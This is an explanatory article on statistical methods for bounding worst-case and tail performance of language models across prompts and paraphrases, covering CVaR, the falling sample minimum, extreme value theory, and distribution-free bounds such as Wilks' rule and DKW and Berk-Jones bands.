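# Statistical guarantees on worst-case and tail performance of language models across prompts

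## Prompts as a population, and what "worst" can mean

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to an input text, called the prompt. Developers and outside evaluators measure these models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a rule for scoring the replies. A benchmark usually words each question in only one way, but users phrase the same request in many ways, and the quality of the reply changes with the phrasing. Researchers who study worst-case and tail performance try to establish how bad the replies to the bad prompts are by testing a limited number of prompts. Such a guarantee has roughly the form "with 95% confidence, at most 5% of prompts get a reply worse than this". Some of the vocabulary comes from finance, where risk managers ask a similar question about portfolio losses.

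Rewording a single request can greatly change a model's score. Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, asked Llama-2-7b-chat, a small open model from Meta, whether an email with the subject line "Dermatologists don't like her!" was spam. With the original wording, the model answered that it probably was, and the reply scored 0.9922 (a judge model's estimate of the chance that the reply beats one from GPT-4 Turbo). When asked to "examine the email topic" instead, the model argued that the email looked legitimate, and the reply scored 0.0005. Smaller edits can also have large effects. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, asked GPT-3.5 Turbo which of two words was longer. It was right 4% of the time when the two words were written without quotation marks and 70% of the time when they were written with them.

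Wording still matters for newer models, though how much depends on the kind of change. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested two commercial models from 2025 on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The most damaging word-level change, such as typos or stray spaces, lowered accuracy by an average of 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 points for GPT-5 with its reasoning set to minimal. The most damaging paraphrase lowered it by 0.4 and 5.7 points, respectively.

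### Loss and its tail

To describe bad prompts in general, an evaluator needs a loss for each response, which is a number from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). A score is one minus the loss, so a score of 0.9 is a loss of 0.1. *Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2024) uses "risk" to mean a property of the whole distribution of losses across a population, such as its mean or its tail.

Take ten prompts, all equally likely, and put their losses in increasing order.

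| Prompt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.95 |

The mean loss is 0.25, which is all an ordinary benchmark average would show. The quantile at level β, called value at risk in finance, is the smallest value ℓ such that at least a share β of prompts have a loss of ℓ or less. For β = 0.8, it is the eighth-lowest loss, 0.30. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst share 1−β of prompts. Here those are prompts 9 and 10, so the CVaR is (0.60 + 0.95)/2 = 0.775. The worst case is the largest loss, 0.95.

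Suppose now that prompts 9 and 10 had losses of 0.35 and 0.40. The 80% quantile would still be 0.30, but the CVaR would drop to 0.375 and the worst case to 0.40. A bound on a quantile therefore limits how often large losses occur but not how large they are, while a bound on the CVaR limits both to some extent.

Papers compute CVaR in different ways. *SHARP (2026)*, a framework for comparing models by the social harm in their replies, uses the 95% CVaR over prompts as its main safety measure and defines it as the mean of all losses at or above the quantile. On the ten losses above, that rule would also include prompt 8 and give 0.617 instead of 0.775. The difference vanishes in a large test with distinct losses, but in a small test it is worth checking which rule a paper uses.

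Unlike the other measures, the worst case does not depend on how likely each prompt is. A prompt that one user in a billion will ever type counts as much as the most common one. The prompt universe is the set of prompts a claim is about, together with the probability of meeting each one where such probabilities exist. The true worst case is 0.95 only if these ten prompts are the whole universe. If an evaluator drew them from a larger set, 0.95 is only the worst loss so far, and further draws can raise it but not lower it.

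### Two populations of prompts

"How does the model do across prompts?" can mean two quite different things, and the literature uses much the same words for both.

In one setting, the system prompt stays fixed and the user queries vary. A system prompt is text that the deployer writes and adds to every query, such as an instruction to be polite and avoid medical advice. The population is then the distribution of queries that the deployed model will face. Zollo and colleagues use this setting to help a company choose a system prompt under which few users get a terrible reply.

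In the other setting, the request is fixed and the population is all the ways of wording it. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, define the "accessibility" of a question as the probability that the model gets it right over meaning-preserving wordings, with the system instructions, tools, decoding method and scoring rule held constant. They admit that the distribution of wordings is "generally unknown", so they use a set of equally weighted paraphrases instead, typically seven to ten per question. One language model wrote the paraphrases and others checked them for equivalence.

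A guarantee about one of these populations does not carry over to the other. A chatbot that fails on 2% of everything users send might fail on 2% of requests in every possible wording and always succeed on the rest, or it might fail on every request in one wording out of fifty. The failure rate over the query population is the same in both cases, but rephrasing a failed request never helps in the first case, while rephrasing it once nearly always works in the second.

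### Two scores that both go by "worst"

"Worst" is also ambiguous when there are many questions and many wordings. Evaluators often put every question into each of several templates, which are fixed instruction wordings with a slot for the question. The results form a grid, and there are two natural ways to define its worst case. The scores below are invented.

| | Template A | Template B | Template C | Worst wording of this question |
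|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Question 2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Question 3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The worst template is B, with an average of 0.5. But if each question meets the wording that suits it least, the average is 0.2. The average of the worst wordings can never be the higher of the two numbers. Pick any template. On each question, the lowest score in the row is at most the score under that template, so the average of the row minimums is at most the template's average. That holds for every template, including the worst one. With *s* for the score of question *j* under template *l*, and *m* questions:

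(1/m) Σⱼ minₗ s(j, l) ≤ minₗ (1/m) Σⱼ s(j, l)

The two sides are equal only when a single template is the worst, or tied for worst, on every question.

Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis from the University of Potsdam, measured something close to this gap in practice. Sadrieh calculated the distance between the best and worst template for each question, averaged these distances, and compared the result with the distance between the best and worst template averages, which can never be larger. In the grid above, the two distances are 0.7 and 0.2, so a fixed ranking of templates leaves about 71% of the per-question spread unexplained. Across eleven datasets and four fine-tuned models of up to 8 billion parameters, the unexplained share averaged 54%. It exceeded 70% on a dataset about whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, and was only 15% on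 HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test where a few templates did poorly on nearly all questions.

So a small drop for the worst template is weak evidence that individual questions are safe, because questions that flip from wrong to right can offset those that flip from right to wrong in the average. The Brittlebench figures above are template-level, since each gives the drop in average score when the most damaging change is applied to all questions. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) similarly found that accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, moved only between 83.9% and 85.3% across four prompt variants. Faghih and colleagues tested other models question by question and found that the median model's answers to 37% of MMLU questions were right in some wordings and wrong in others.

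When replies are scored only as right or wrong, the per-question worst is the share of questions that the model answers correctly in every wording tried. *Same Question, Different Answers (2026)* calls this reliable capability and recommends reporting it with the expected accuracy over paraphrases and the share of questions that the model gets right in at least one wording. These measures can distinguish models with similar accuracy. Faghih and colleagues compared four models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The models' accuracies were within 2.8 points of each other, but the shares of problems they solved in every wording differed by up to 11.1 points.

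The appropriate meaning of "worst" depends on who picks the wording. A company that puts all its users' inputs into one template cares about that template's average score. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, estimate the distribution of template averages and suggest its 5% quantile as the low-end performance for a user unfamiliar with prompt engineering. That seems right for someone who phrases every request in the same style, when that style happens to work badly. Someone with a single question might happen to use its worst wording. Cao and colleagues had such people in mind when they chose to measure performance on the worst wording of each request, because they argue that real queries rarely split into a fixed instruction and an input. With eleven wordings per request, Llama-2-70b-chat averaged 29.2 out of 100 across all wordings and 9.4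 on the worst wording of each request.

### Question, wording and chance

Models usually pick each next word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a good reply one time and a bad one the next. The loss therefore varies with the question, its wording, and the randomness in the model's reply.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) uses the law of total variance to split a score's total variance into the variance between questions' expected scores and the average variance between repeated replies to the same question. Averaging over many replies reduces only the second part, which is due to chance.

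Wording needs its own variance term, and published estimates of its share differ partly because the studies split different variances. Messing splits the variance of a benchmark average on MMLU, attributing about 80% to questions and 2.7% to all the prompt terms together. In such an average, flips between right and wrong on single questions largely cancel. Romanou and colleagues split the variance of individual right-or-wrong outcomes and attribute up to half of a model's variance to changes in the prompt, which include typos and padding. They ran each prompt once, so their figure for wording includes some chance variation and is, as they note, an upper bound.

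Faghih and colleagues separated the effect of wording from that of chance by sampling each wording five times. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, two replies from Qwen-3 8B to the same wording differed in correctness 6.6% of the time, while replies to two different wordings differed 17.2% of the time. Even with greedy decoding, where the model always takes the most likely next word, repeated runs of one wording differed in correctness in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases. On open-ended tasks, chance can have a larger effect than wording. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks (2026)* reports that repeated sampling explained 34% of the variance in the number of ideas a model produced, and the prompt explained 4%.

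A claim about a tail needs a stated scope, either outputs or prompts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions (2026)*, for example, covers a tail over outputs. It holds the query fixed and estimates the probability that the model gives a harmful reply to it, down to about one in ten thousand. A claim about a tail over prompts also needs a convention for handling the randomness in replies, such as scoring one reply per prompt or averaging the loss over many replies. These two conventions can give different tails for the same model.

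### What a sample can support

The evaluator sees only a sample of the prompts, so any statement about the rest depends on how that sample was chosen. The usual assumption is that the prompts are drawn independently from one distribution, so that knowing one gives no information about the next. Zollo and colleagues require this of their test queries, and the distribution must be the same as in deployment.

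Some methods need only exchangeability, which means that reordering the items does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable, but exchangeable items need not be independent. For example, cards from a well-shuffled deck are exchangeable, yet once an ace is dealt, the next card is less likely to be an ace. A hundred queries that an evaluator picks at random from a log, without replacement, are also exchangeable but not independent.

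Paraphrases may not even be exchangeable. To build a benchmark, Cao and colleagues asked GPT-4 for ten paraphrases in one reply and then revised them by hand. The model generated the tenth with the other nine in its context, so the tenth may not behave like the first. Cao and colleagues claimed no guarantee. Messing treats prompt variants as exchangeable only if they keep the same task, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring. A variant that tells the model to reason step by step is better treated as a separate condition.

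Nearly every guarantee involves two small probabilities that are easy to confuse. The tail mass ε is the share of the prompt distribution that may be worse than the certified level. The failure probability δ is the chance, over the draw of the test sample, that the stated bound is wrong. Zollo and colleagues give the example of an organisation that wants to be 95% sure that at least 92.5% of its chatbot's replies have a toxicity score below 0.05. Here ε is 0.075 and δ is 0.05. Even if the bound holds, up to 7.5% of replies in everyday use may be more toxic than the limit. The 5% is the risk of drawing an unusually benign set of test queries and therefore approving a system prompt that does not meet the target.

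Lowering δ weakens a bound only slightly. *BEAVER (2025)*, a tool that bounds the chance of a forbidden output for each prompt, also uses 300 random draws per task to bound the share of risky prompts in a distribution. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% reduced its lower bounds by only one or two points. Lowering ε requires many more draws, because an evaluator needs about a hundred to expect even one from the worst 1% of prompts.

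Both ε and δ are probabilities over drawn prompts, so they have no meaning unless the guarantee specifies how prompts are drawn. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) points out that a tail probability depends on both the model and the prompt distribution, so the same model has a different tail under a different distribution.

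## Why the lowest score keeps falling as more wordings are tried

To find out how badly a model does on the worst wording of a request, evaluators usually try several wordings and report the lowest score, called the sample minimum. Trying another wording can lower this minimum but never raise it, so the reported score depends on the number of wordings tried as well as on the model. An evaluator who tries a hundred wordings will usually report a lower score than one who tries ten on the same model.

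### The expected minimum

Suppose that the evaluator draws n wordings independently from one distribution and that each gets a score between 0 and 1. Let F(x) be the probability that a randomly drawn wording scores x or less. The minimum exceeds x only when all n wordings score above x. Each does so with probability 1 − F(x), so all of them do with probability (1 − F(x))ⁿ. For any quantity between 0 and 1, the average equals the area under the curve that gives its probability of exceeding x. The expected value of the minimum Mₙ is therefore

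E[Mₙ] = ∫₀¹ (1 − F(x))ⁿ dx

*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which is about training models so that the best of several attempts is good, derives the corresponding formula for the expected maximum in the same way.

Subtracting the formula for n + 1 draws from the formula for n gives the effect of one more wording:

E[Mₙ] − E[Mₙ₊₁] = ∫₀¹ F(x)(1 − F(x))ⁿ dx

The integrand is positive wherever F(x) lies strictly between 0 and 1, that is, at every score level that some wordings exceed and others do not. So every additional draw lowers the expected minimum, unless all wordings score the same. The expected minimum is an average over many evaluators who each draw their own wordings. In a single test, the minimum falls in jumps and may stay the same for a long time.

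The drops also shrink as n grows, because each further draw multiplies the integrand by 1 − F(x), which is never more than 1. A plot of the expected minimum against n therefore flattens for every possible F, so the flattening is not evidence that evaluators have nearly found the worst wording.

### Two curves that flatten

If the scores for a request's wordings are spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.9, the expected minimum over n randomly chosen wordings is 0.5 + 0.4/(n + 1). This is 0.70 for one wording, 0.54 for ten and 0.504 for a hundred. Here the curve flattens because the minimum is close to the lowest possible score, and an evaluator who stops at ten wordings overestimates that score by only about 0.04 on average.

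Now suppose that 1% of the wordings score 0.2 and the rest score 0.8. The expected minimum is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.99ⁿ, which is about 0.74 at n = 10, 0.42 at n = 100 and 0.23 at n = 300. At n = 10, this curve looks about as flat as the one for the evenly spread population, because the eleventh wording lowers the expected minimum by about 0.005 here and 0.003 there. But the expected minimum can still fall by 0.54 here, compared with 0.04 there.

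A single evaluator would not see the lowest score fall gradually. About 90% of evaluators who draw ten wordings from the second population see a score of 0.8 every time, as do 37% of those who draw a hundred. An early plateau therefore does not show that the lowest score has been found. A long run of good scores limits how common bad wordings can be, but not how bad they are. The gap between good and bad scores in this population is plausible, since the two wordings of the spam question about dermatologists were even further apart.

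### A fall caused by noise alone

The scores so far were exact, but an evaluator usually estimates a wording's score from a limited number of questions. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly under every wording, and the evaluator tests each wording on its own random set of 100 questions. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in a measured score, is √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. Some wordings will score below 80% because they were tested on an unlucky set of questions, and the lowest score will belong to the unluckiest wording.

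If the errors follow a normal distribution, the expected minimum is about 74% for ten wordings, 70% for a hundred and 67% for a thousand. Counts of correct answers have a slightly longer lower tail than the normal distribution, which lowers the thousand-wording figure by a little under a point. An evaluator could therefore report a 13-point drop for the worst of a thousand wordings even when wording has no effect.

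| Wordings tried | Scores spread evenly from 0.5 to 0.9 | 1% score 0.2, the rest 0.8 | All truly 0.8, each measured on 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.67 |

With ten wordings, the last two populations have the same expected minimum to two decimal places, although one contains some terrible wordings and the other contains no bad ones.

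Most evaluators test every wording on the same questions, which makes this bias smaller. If the 100 questions happen to be hard, all the wordings score low together. This shared error doesn't spread the scores apart, so only the part of the error that differs between wordings lowers the expected minimum. If the errors of any two wordings have correlation ρ, that part has a standard error of 4√(1 − ρ) points. With ρ = 0.75 it is 2 points, and the expected minimums become about 77%, 75% and 73.5%. In the extreme case, the wording never affects whether the model answers a question correctly. All the wordings then get the same score and the bias disappears, but the shared error remains, so that score can still be 4 points too high or too low.

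van Hasselt (2013), in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, studied the general problem of taking the best of several noisy averages. The results also hold for the worst, with the direction reversed. On average, the lowest measured score is never above the lowest true score, and it is below it whenever noise can make the wrong wording look worst. A bound that van Hasselt quotes limits the size of the bias without assuming any shape for the errors. For ten wordings with standard errors of 4 points, the bias is at most 12 points, about twice what normal errors produce. Wordings that are all equally good, as in the example above, are the worst case for this bias.

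One remedy is to find the lowest-scoring wording on one set of questions and report its score on a fresh set. This gives the right answer on average when all wordings are equally good. When they differ, the wording that scores lowest on the first set is sometimes not the worst, so the fresh score is too high on average. Van Hasselt illustrates errors in both directions with an experiment by Varma and Simon, who tuned a classifier on an artificial problem where its true error rate was 50%. The lowest error rate over all settings was 41.7%, while choosing the setting and measuring its error on separate data gave 54.2%. Van Hasselt also points out that, for normal and many other score distributions, no method of estimating the best or worst true average is unbiased in every case.

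Evaluators can check whether an extreme score is more extreme than chance would produce. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, did this for the best of many prompts. They compared 36 prompts for detecting toxic comments with a starting prompt, scoring each by its accuracy on whichever of eight identity groups it handled worst. The best prompt beat the starting one by 1.9 points. They then resampled the test examples thousands of times, subtracted each prompt's observed gain so that any remaining gain came from chance, and recorded the largest remaining gain each time. These largest gains averaged 2.7 points, so chance alone could easily explain the best prompt's gain. The same procedure would test a worst prompt if it recorded the largest loss instead.

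Their results also show that taking a second minimum adds noise. Worst-group accuracy is itself the lowest of several estimates, each based on only part of the test. On all three of their benchmarks, chance raised the best prompt's score about three times as much by this measure as by accuracy on the whole test. The score for each question's worst wording is a minimum over even smaller samples, often single replies, so chance in those replies can lower it a good deal.

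### How the lower end of F sets the speed

For large n, (1 − F(x))ⁿ is close to zero except where F(x) is about 1/n or smaller, so how fast the minimum falls depends only on the shape of F near its lower end. Pruszczyk and Schehr (2026), in *Extreme value statistics and some applications in statistical physics*, give a rule of thumb for the maximum that can be adapted to the minimum. The typical minimum is near the score μ for which n × F(μ) ≈ 1, because about one wording in a sample of n should then score μ or less. In the evenly spread population this gives μ = 0.5 + 0.4/n, which is nearly the exact answer. In the population with 1% of bad wordings, F is 0.01 everywhere between 0.2 and 0.8, so the typical minimum drops from 0.8 to 0.2 when n is around 100.

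A theorem due to Fisher, Tippett and Gnedenko describes the whole distribution of the minimum Mₙ, much as the central limit theorem does for averages. Suppose that for each n we can choose numbers aₙ and bₙ, with bₙ positive, so that the distribution of (Mₙ − aₙ)/bₙ approaches a fixed distribution as n grows. If that limit is not concentrated at a single point, it belongs to one of three families, named after Fréchet, Gumbel and Weibull.

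The Fréchet family arises when the tail has no end and thins out only as a power of the distance, which cannot happen at the lower end of scores that stop at 0. The Weibull family arises when scores have a lowest possible value a and F rises from it like a power, F(x) ≈ c(x − a)^α. In that case, for any y > 0,

P(Mₙ > a + y(cn)^(−1/α)) → exp(−y^α) as n → ∞

The distance between the minimum and the lower limit a therefore shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/α). Evenly spread scores have α = 1, so ten times as many wordings cut the distance to a tenth. With α = 3, very few wordings score near the bottom, and an evaluator needs eight times as many to halve the distance. With α = 1/2, low scores are common, and ten times as many wordings cut the distance to a hundredth.

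Tails that thin out faster than any power, such as those of the normal errors in the noise example, lead to the Gumbel family. Pruszczyk and Schehr give the typical extreme of n normal draws as about σ√(2 ln n) from the mean, where σ is the standard deviation. This distance keeps growing as n increases, but very slowly. They warn that the approximation has particularly large errors at finite n. In the noise example, with a thousand wordings and σ = 4 points, it gives a fall of about 15 points, while the expected fall is 13.

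The theorem does not guarantee that a limiting shape exists. The population with 1% of bad wordings has none, because for large n nearly every sample has a minimum of exactly 0.2, and rescaling cannot spread out identical values. The theorem also describes only very large n, and a modest sample may contain nothing from the lower tail of F. Fifty draws from that population have a 61% chance of including no bad wording, in which case 0.8 looks like the lowest possible score. Extrapolating from a sample therefore requires an assumption about the unseen tail. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) makes one by fitting a Gumbel tail to the riskiest queries.

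### When the wordings run out

The expected minimum can fall forever only if there are always new wordings to draw. If the prompt universe is a fixed list of N wordings, the sample minimum equals the list's true minimum once the evaluator has tried them all. If one wording is the worst and the evaluator draws at random without repeats, the chance of having found it after n draws is n/N. With a list of eleven wordings, five draws include the worst one 45% of the time. Drawing with repeats is less efficient, since even eleven draws miss it about 35% of the time.

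Once the evaluator has tried every wording on the list, no uncertainty remains about which wordings were drawn. Each score may still be noisy, in which case the lowest measured score is still biased downwards. The minimum can also fall again if someone adds a twelfth wording to the list.

### Comparing minimums at the same number of wordings

The lowest scores from two samples of wordings cannot be compared unless both sample sizes are reported. If one laboratory reports a lowest score of 0.50 and another reports 0.55, the first may have the weaker model or may only have tried more wordings.

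Evaluators can fix this when they have the individual scores. They choose a number of wordings k that every test reached and estimate the expected minimum at that k. For a test with N wordings, this means taking every possible subset of k wordings, finding the lowest score in each, and averaging the results. There is no need to list the subsets. Put the scores in increasing order, x₍₁₎ ≤ x₍₂₎ ≤ … ≤ x₍N₎. The j-th score is the lowest in a subset when the other k − 1 members all come from the N − j scores above it, so the average is

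Êₖ = Σⱼ [C(N − j, k − 1) / C(N, k)] × x₍ⱼ₎, for j = 1 to N − k + 1

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The order of tied scores does not affect the result.

Suppose the first laboratory tried six wordings, with scores of 0.50, 0.62, 0.70, 0.74, 0.80 and 0.84, and the second tried three, with scores of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.71. To compare both models on the same number of wordings, k = 3, we take the lowest score in each of the 20 subsets of three from the first laboratory's six. It is 0.50 in ten subsets, 0.62 in six, 0.70 in three and 0.74 in one, for an average of 0.578. The second laboratory has only one subset of three, with a minimum of 0.55. The first laboratory's model therefore does slightly better on three wordings, even though its reported minimum is lower.

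The method comes from research on how to report results from tuning a model's settings. *Show Your Work* (2019) proposed reporting the expected best result for each number of trials, so that a laboratory with a large computing budget does not look better just because it ran more trials. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, showed that the original estimator underestimates the maximum on average because it in effect allows the same trial to appear more than once in a subset. For the same reason, it overestimates a minimum on average. They proved that averaging over subsets without repeats is unbiased if the trials are independent draws from one distribution. *ProofOptimizer* (2025) gives this unbiased estimator with the counting argument above, and obtains the minimum by reversing the sign of every value, estimating the maximum, and reversing the sign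 of the result. The binomial coefficients become enormous when N is large, so *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) cancels common factors and multiplies simple ratios instead.

The expected lowest measured score among k wordings can be estimated without bias, although van Hasselt's result rules out an unbiased estimate of the lowest true score. Because measured scores include noise, the estimate corrects for the number of wordings but not for the number of questions. Ten equally good wordings with a true score of 80% have an expected lowest measured score of about 74% when each is tested on its own 100 questions, and about 77% when each has 400. A fair comparison of two tests therefore requires the same k and the same questions, or at least the same number of questions.

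An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, compared three estimators on simulated samples of 30 scores. The unbiased one varied most from sample to sample, and this disadvantage grew with subset size. The older estimator with repeats had a smaller average squared error despite its bias. In a comparison of two text classifiers at the full number of trials, the unbiased estimator also picked the wrong classifier more often. When k = N, the only subset is the whole sample and the estimate is the sample minimum, so it makes sense to choose k well below N where possible.

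Confidence intervals are harder to get. The usual method, the bootstrap, draws new samples from the observed scores and measures how much the estimate varies, but no resampled score can be more extreme than the most extreme one observed. Tang and colleagues simulated tests with 50 trials and found that nominal 95% intervals for the expected maximum contained the true value only about 70% of the time once the subset size reached 20.

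The estimate also cannot go beyond k = N. Cao and colleagues averaged over subsets in this way to decide how many paraphrases to write, and they judged that the scores "converge quickly", but the eleventh wording still lowered Llama-2-70b-chat's average worst score from 9.93 to 9.38. The estimated curve flattens for any set of scores, as the expected minimum itself does. A minimum can fall far after a slow start, as it did in the results from *ProofOptimizer*, a model that shortens computer-checked proofs. On a set of competition problems, the shortest of four attempts averaged 1,112 tokens, only 8 fewer than a single attempt. The shortest of 1,024 attempts averaged 987, and the last doubling, from 512 attempts, still removed 17 tokens.

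## Bounds on the tail that need no assumption about its shape

Predicting how far scores can fall below the lowest one in a sample requires an assumption about untested prompts, but bounding how common such scores are does not. Distribution-free methods give this bound whatever the shape of the distribution, as long as the evaluator draws the prompts independently from it. Statisticians usually write these bounds in terms of loss, so the worst draw is now the one with the largest loss.

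### The zero-exceedance rule

The simplest bound uses only the worst of n independent draws. With confidence 1 − δ, at most a fraction ε = 1 − δ^(1/n) of the distribution is worse than that draw.

1. Let q be the quantile at level 1 − ε. At most a share ε of prompts have a loss above q, and a single draw has a loss below q with probability at most 1 − ε.
2. If any of the n draws has a loss of q or more, the worst draw does too, so at most a share ε of prompts are worse than it. The claim can therefore be false only if all n draws have losses below q.
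3. The draws are independent, so this happens with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. Setting (1 − ε)ⁿ = δ and solving for ε gives the rule.

Solving for n instead gives the number of draws to plan for, which is ln δ / ln(1 − ε), rounded up.

| Tail mass ε | Draws for δ = 0.05 | Draws for δ = 0.01 | Draws for δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 | 66 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 | 135 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 688 |
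| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 6,905 |

At 95% confidence, n is about 3/ε. Making the tail mass ε ten times smaller takes about ten times as many draws, while raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% takes only 2.3 times as many. The formula does not depend on the number of possible prompts, so 59 draws support the same claim whether there are a thousand wordings or a billion.

Like any bound on a quantile, the rule does not limit how bad the remaining prompts are. In the earlier population, where 1% of wordings are bad, an evaluator who draws 59 wordings has about a 55% chance of seeing only scores of 0.8. In that case, the evaluator can correctly report, with 95% confidence, that at most 5% of wordings score below 0.8, but cannot tell whether those wordings score 0.7 or 0.

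Samuel Wilks published the underlying equation in 1941 to set tolerance limits, which are values that a stated share of a population stays within. Nuclear engineers now use it to analyse reactor safety. They repeatedly simulate an accident with randomly chosen inputs and take the worst result as a limit on the 95th percentile. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks’ One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, note that as few as 59 runs are enough, but that the resulting limit tends to be well above the true 95th percentile. This is expected because the worst of 59 draws lies on average at about the 98.3rd percentile.

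Control engineers derived similar bounds for a problem closer to prompt testing. They wanted to know how badly a controller could perform when physical quantities such as mass and friction were uncertain, but checking every combination was too slow. *Probabilistic robustness analysis* (Tempo, Bai and Dabbene, 1997) gives explicit sample sizes for testing random combinations instead, and these are much smaller than the classical ones. The method works even if the uncertain quantities don't vary randomly in real life, because the engineer can choose a distribution and sample from it. An evaluator who samples paraphrases does the same thing, and the resulting bound applies to the distribution the evaluator chose.

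### Allowing for some bad draws

A single freak prompt can make the worst draw useless as a limit. If it has a loss of 1, the rule says only that few prompts have a loss above 1, which was never in doubt. Evaluators who can afford more draws can use the k-th worst one instead. At most a share ε of the distribution is worse than the k-th worst draw, with confidence 1 − δ, if

Σⱼ C(n, j) εʲ (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ʲ ≤ δ, for j = 0 to k − 1

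By the same reasoning, the claim can be false only if fewer than k draws have a loss of q or more, and the left-hand side is the maximum probability of that. With k = 1, the sum reduces to (1 − ε)ⁿ.

For ε = δ = 5%, an evaluator needs 59 draws to use the worst loss as the limit, 93 to use the second worst, 124 for the third and 153 for the fourth. With 500 draws, the evaluator can use the 17th worst, which lies on average at the 96.6th percentile and so overestimates the 95th percentile by less than the worst of 59 does. The evaluator must fix k before seeing the losses, because choosing k afterward to get a more favorable limit would invalidate the confidence level.

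Often the evaluator already knows which loss counts as a failure and wants to know how common failures are. If x of n draws fail, the largest failure rate compatible with that result is the p at which x or fewer failures would have probability exactly δ:

P(Binomial(n, p) ≤ x) = δ

This is the upper end of the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion. With no failures, the bound is again 1 − δ^(1/n). For 100 draws and 95% confidence, it is 3.0% after no failures, 4.7% after one, 6.2% after two and 10.2% after five. Software often reports the two-sided version, which divides δ between an upper and a lower limit. With no failures in 59 draws, the two-sided 95% interval has an upper limit of 6.1%, while the one-sided limit is 5%.

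Common approximations can be badly wrong when failures are rare. *Finite Sample Nonparametric Inference and Large Sample Efficiency* (Romano and Wolf, 2000) describes a distribution that gives 1 with a tiny probability and 0 otherwise. A sample from it will probably be all zeros. The bootstrap resamples those zeros and returns an interval containing only zero, which excludes the true mean. If a model fails on 0.1% of prompts, this happens in about 90% of tests with 100 randomly drawn prompts, even if the interval's stated confidence is 95%. The Clopper–Pearson upper limit for such a sample is 3.0%, which is much looser but correct.

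### Bounding every quantile at once

The k-th worst draw bounds a single quantile that the evaluator picked in advance. An evaluator who wants to report several quantiles, or an average over all the worst prompts, needs bounds that all hold at the same time. A confidence band provides them by giving a lower bound on F(x), the share of prompts with a loss of x or less, for every x at once.

The best-known band comes from an inequality due to Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz (DKW). If Fₙ(x) is the share of the n draws with a loss of x or less, then with confidence 1 − δ (for δ up to one half),

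F(x) ≥ Fₙ(x) − √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)) for every x

For n = 500 and δ = 0.05, the subtracted term is 5.5 percentage points. To show that 95% of prompts have a loss of x or less, an evaluator would need at least 100.5% of the draws to have such a loss, which is impossible. The DKW band therefore gives no upper limit on the 95th percentile, although the 17th worst of the same 500 draws does. An evaluator needs 600 draws to limit the 95th percentile with the band, and 14,979 to limit the 99th. For a single quantile chosen in advance, the zero-exceedance rule requires only 59 draws for the 95th percentile and 299 for the 99th.

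The band is weak in the tail because it has the same width everywhere. With 500 draws, the measured share of prompts below the median loss typically varies by 2.2 percentage points from one sample to the next, but the share below the 95th percentile varies by only about 1 point. A band designed for the tail can be narrower there.

The Berk–Jones band uses the distribution of each ordered loss. Let X₍ᵢ₎ be the i-th smallest of the n losses. If the losses have no ties, F(X₍ᵢ₎) has the same distribution as the i-th smallest of n independent uniform random numbers between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of losses. This is the Beta(i, n − i + 1) distribution, which is narrow when i is close to n. Berk and Jones choose one small probability s and give each F(X₍ᵢ₎) a lower limit bᵢ that it falls below with probability s. They make s small enough that all n limits hold together with probability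 1 − δ. For the largest loss, X₍ₙ₎, the limit is s^(1/n). This would be the zero-exceedance rule if s equaled δ, but s must be smaller than δ because all n limits have to hold together.

In *Quantile Risk Control*, Snell, Zollo and colleagues (2022) used such bands to derive guarantees for machine-learning systems. Their method computes a lower limit on F, converts it into an upper limit on every quantile, and averages those upper limits with the weights the chosen risk measure requires. They also added a truncated version. To bound the worst 10% of losses, for example, it drops the limits for small losses, which do not affect the result. Fewer limits then have to hold at once, so each can be tighter. Zollo and colleagues later used the method to choose a system prompt.

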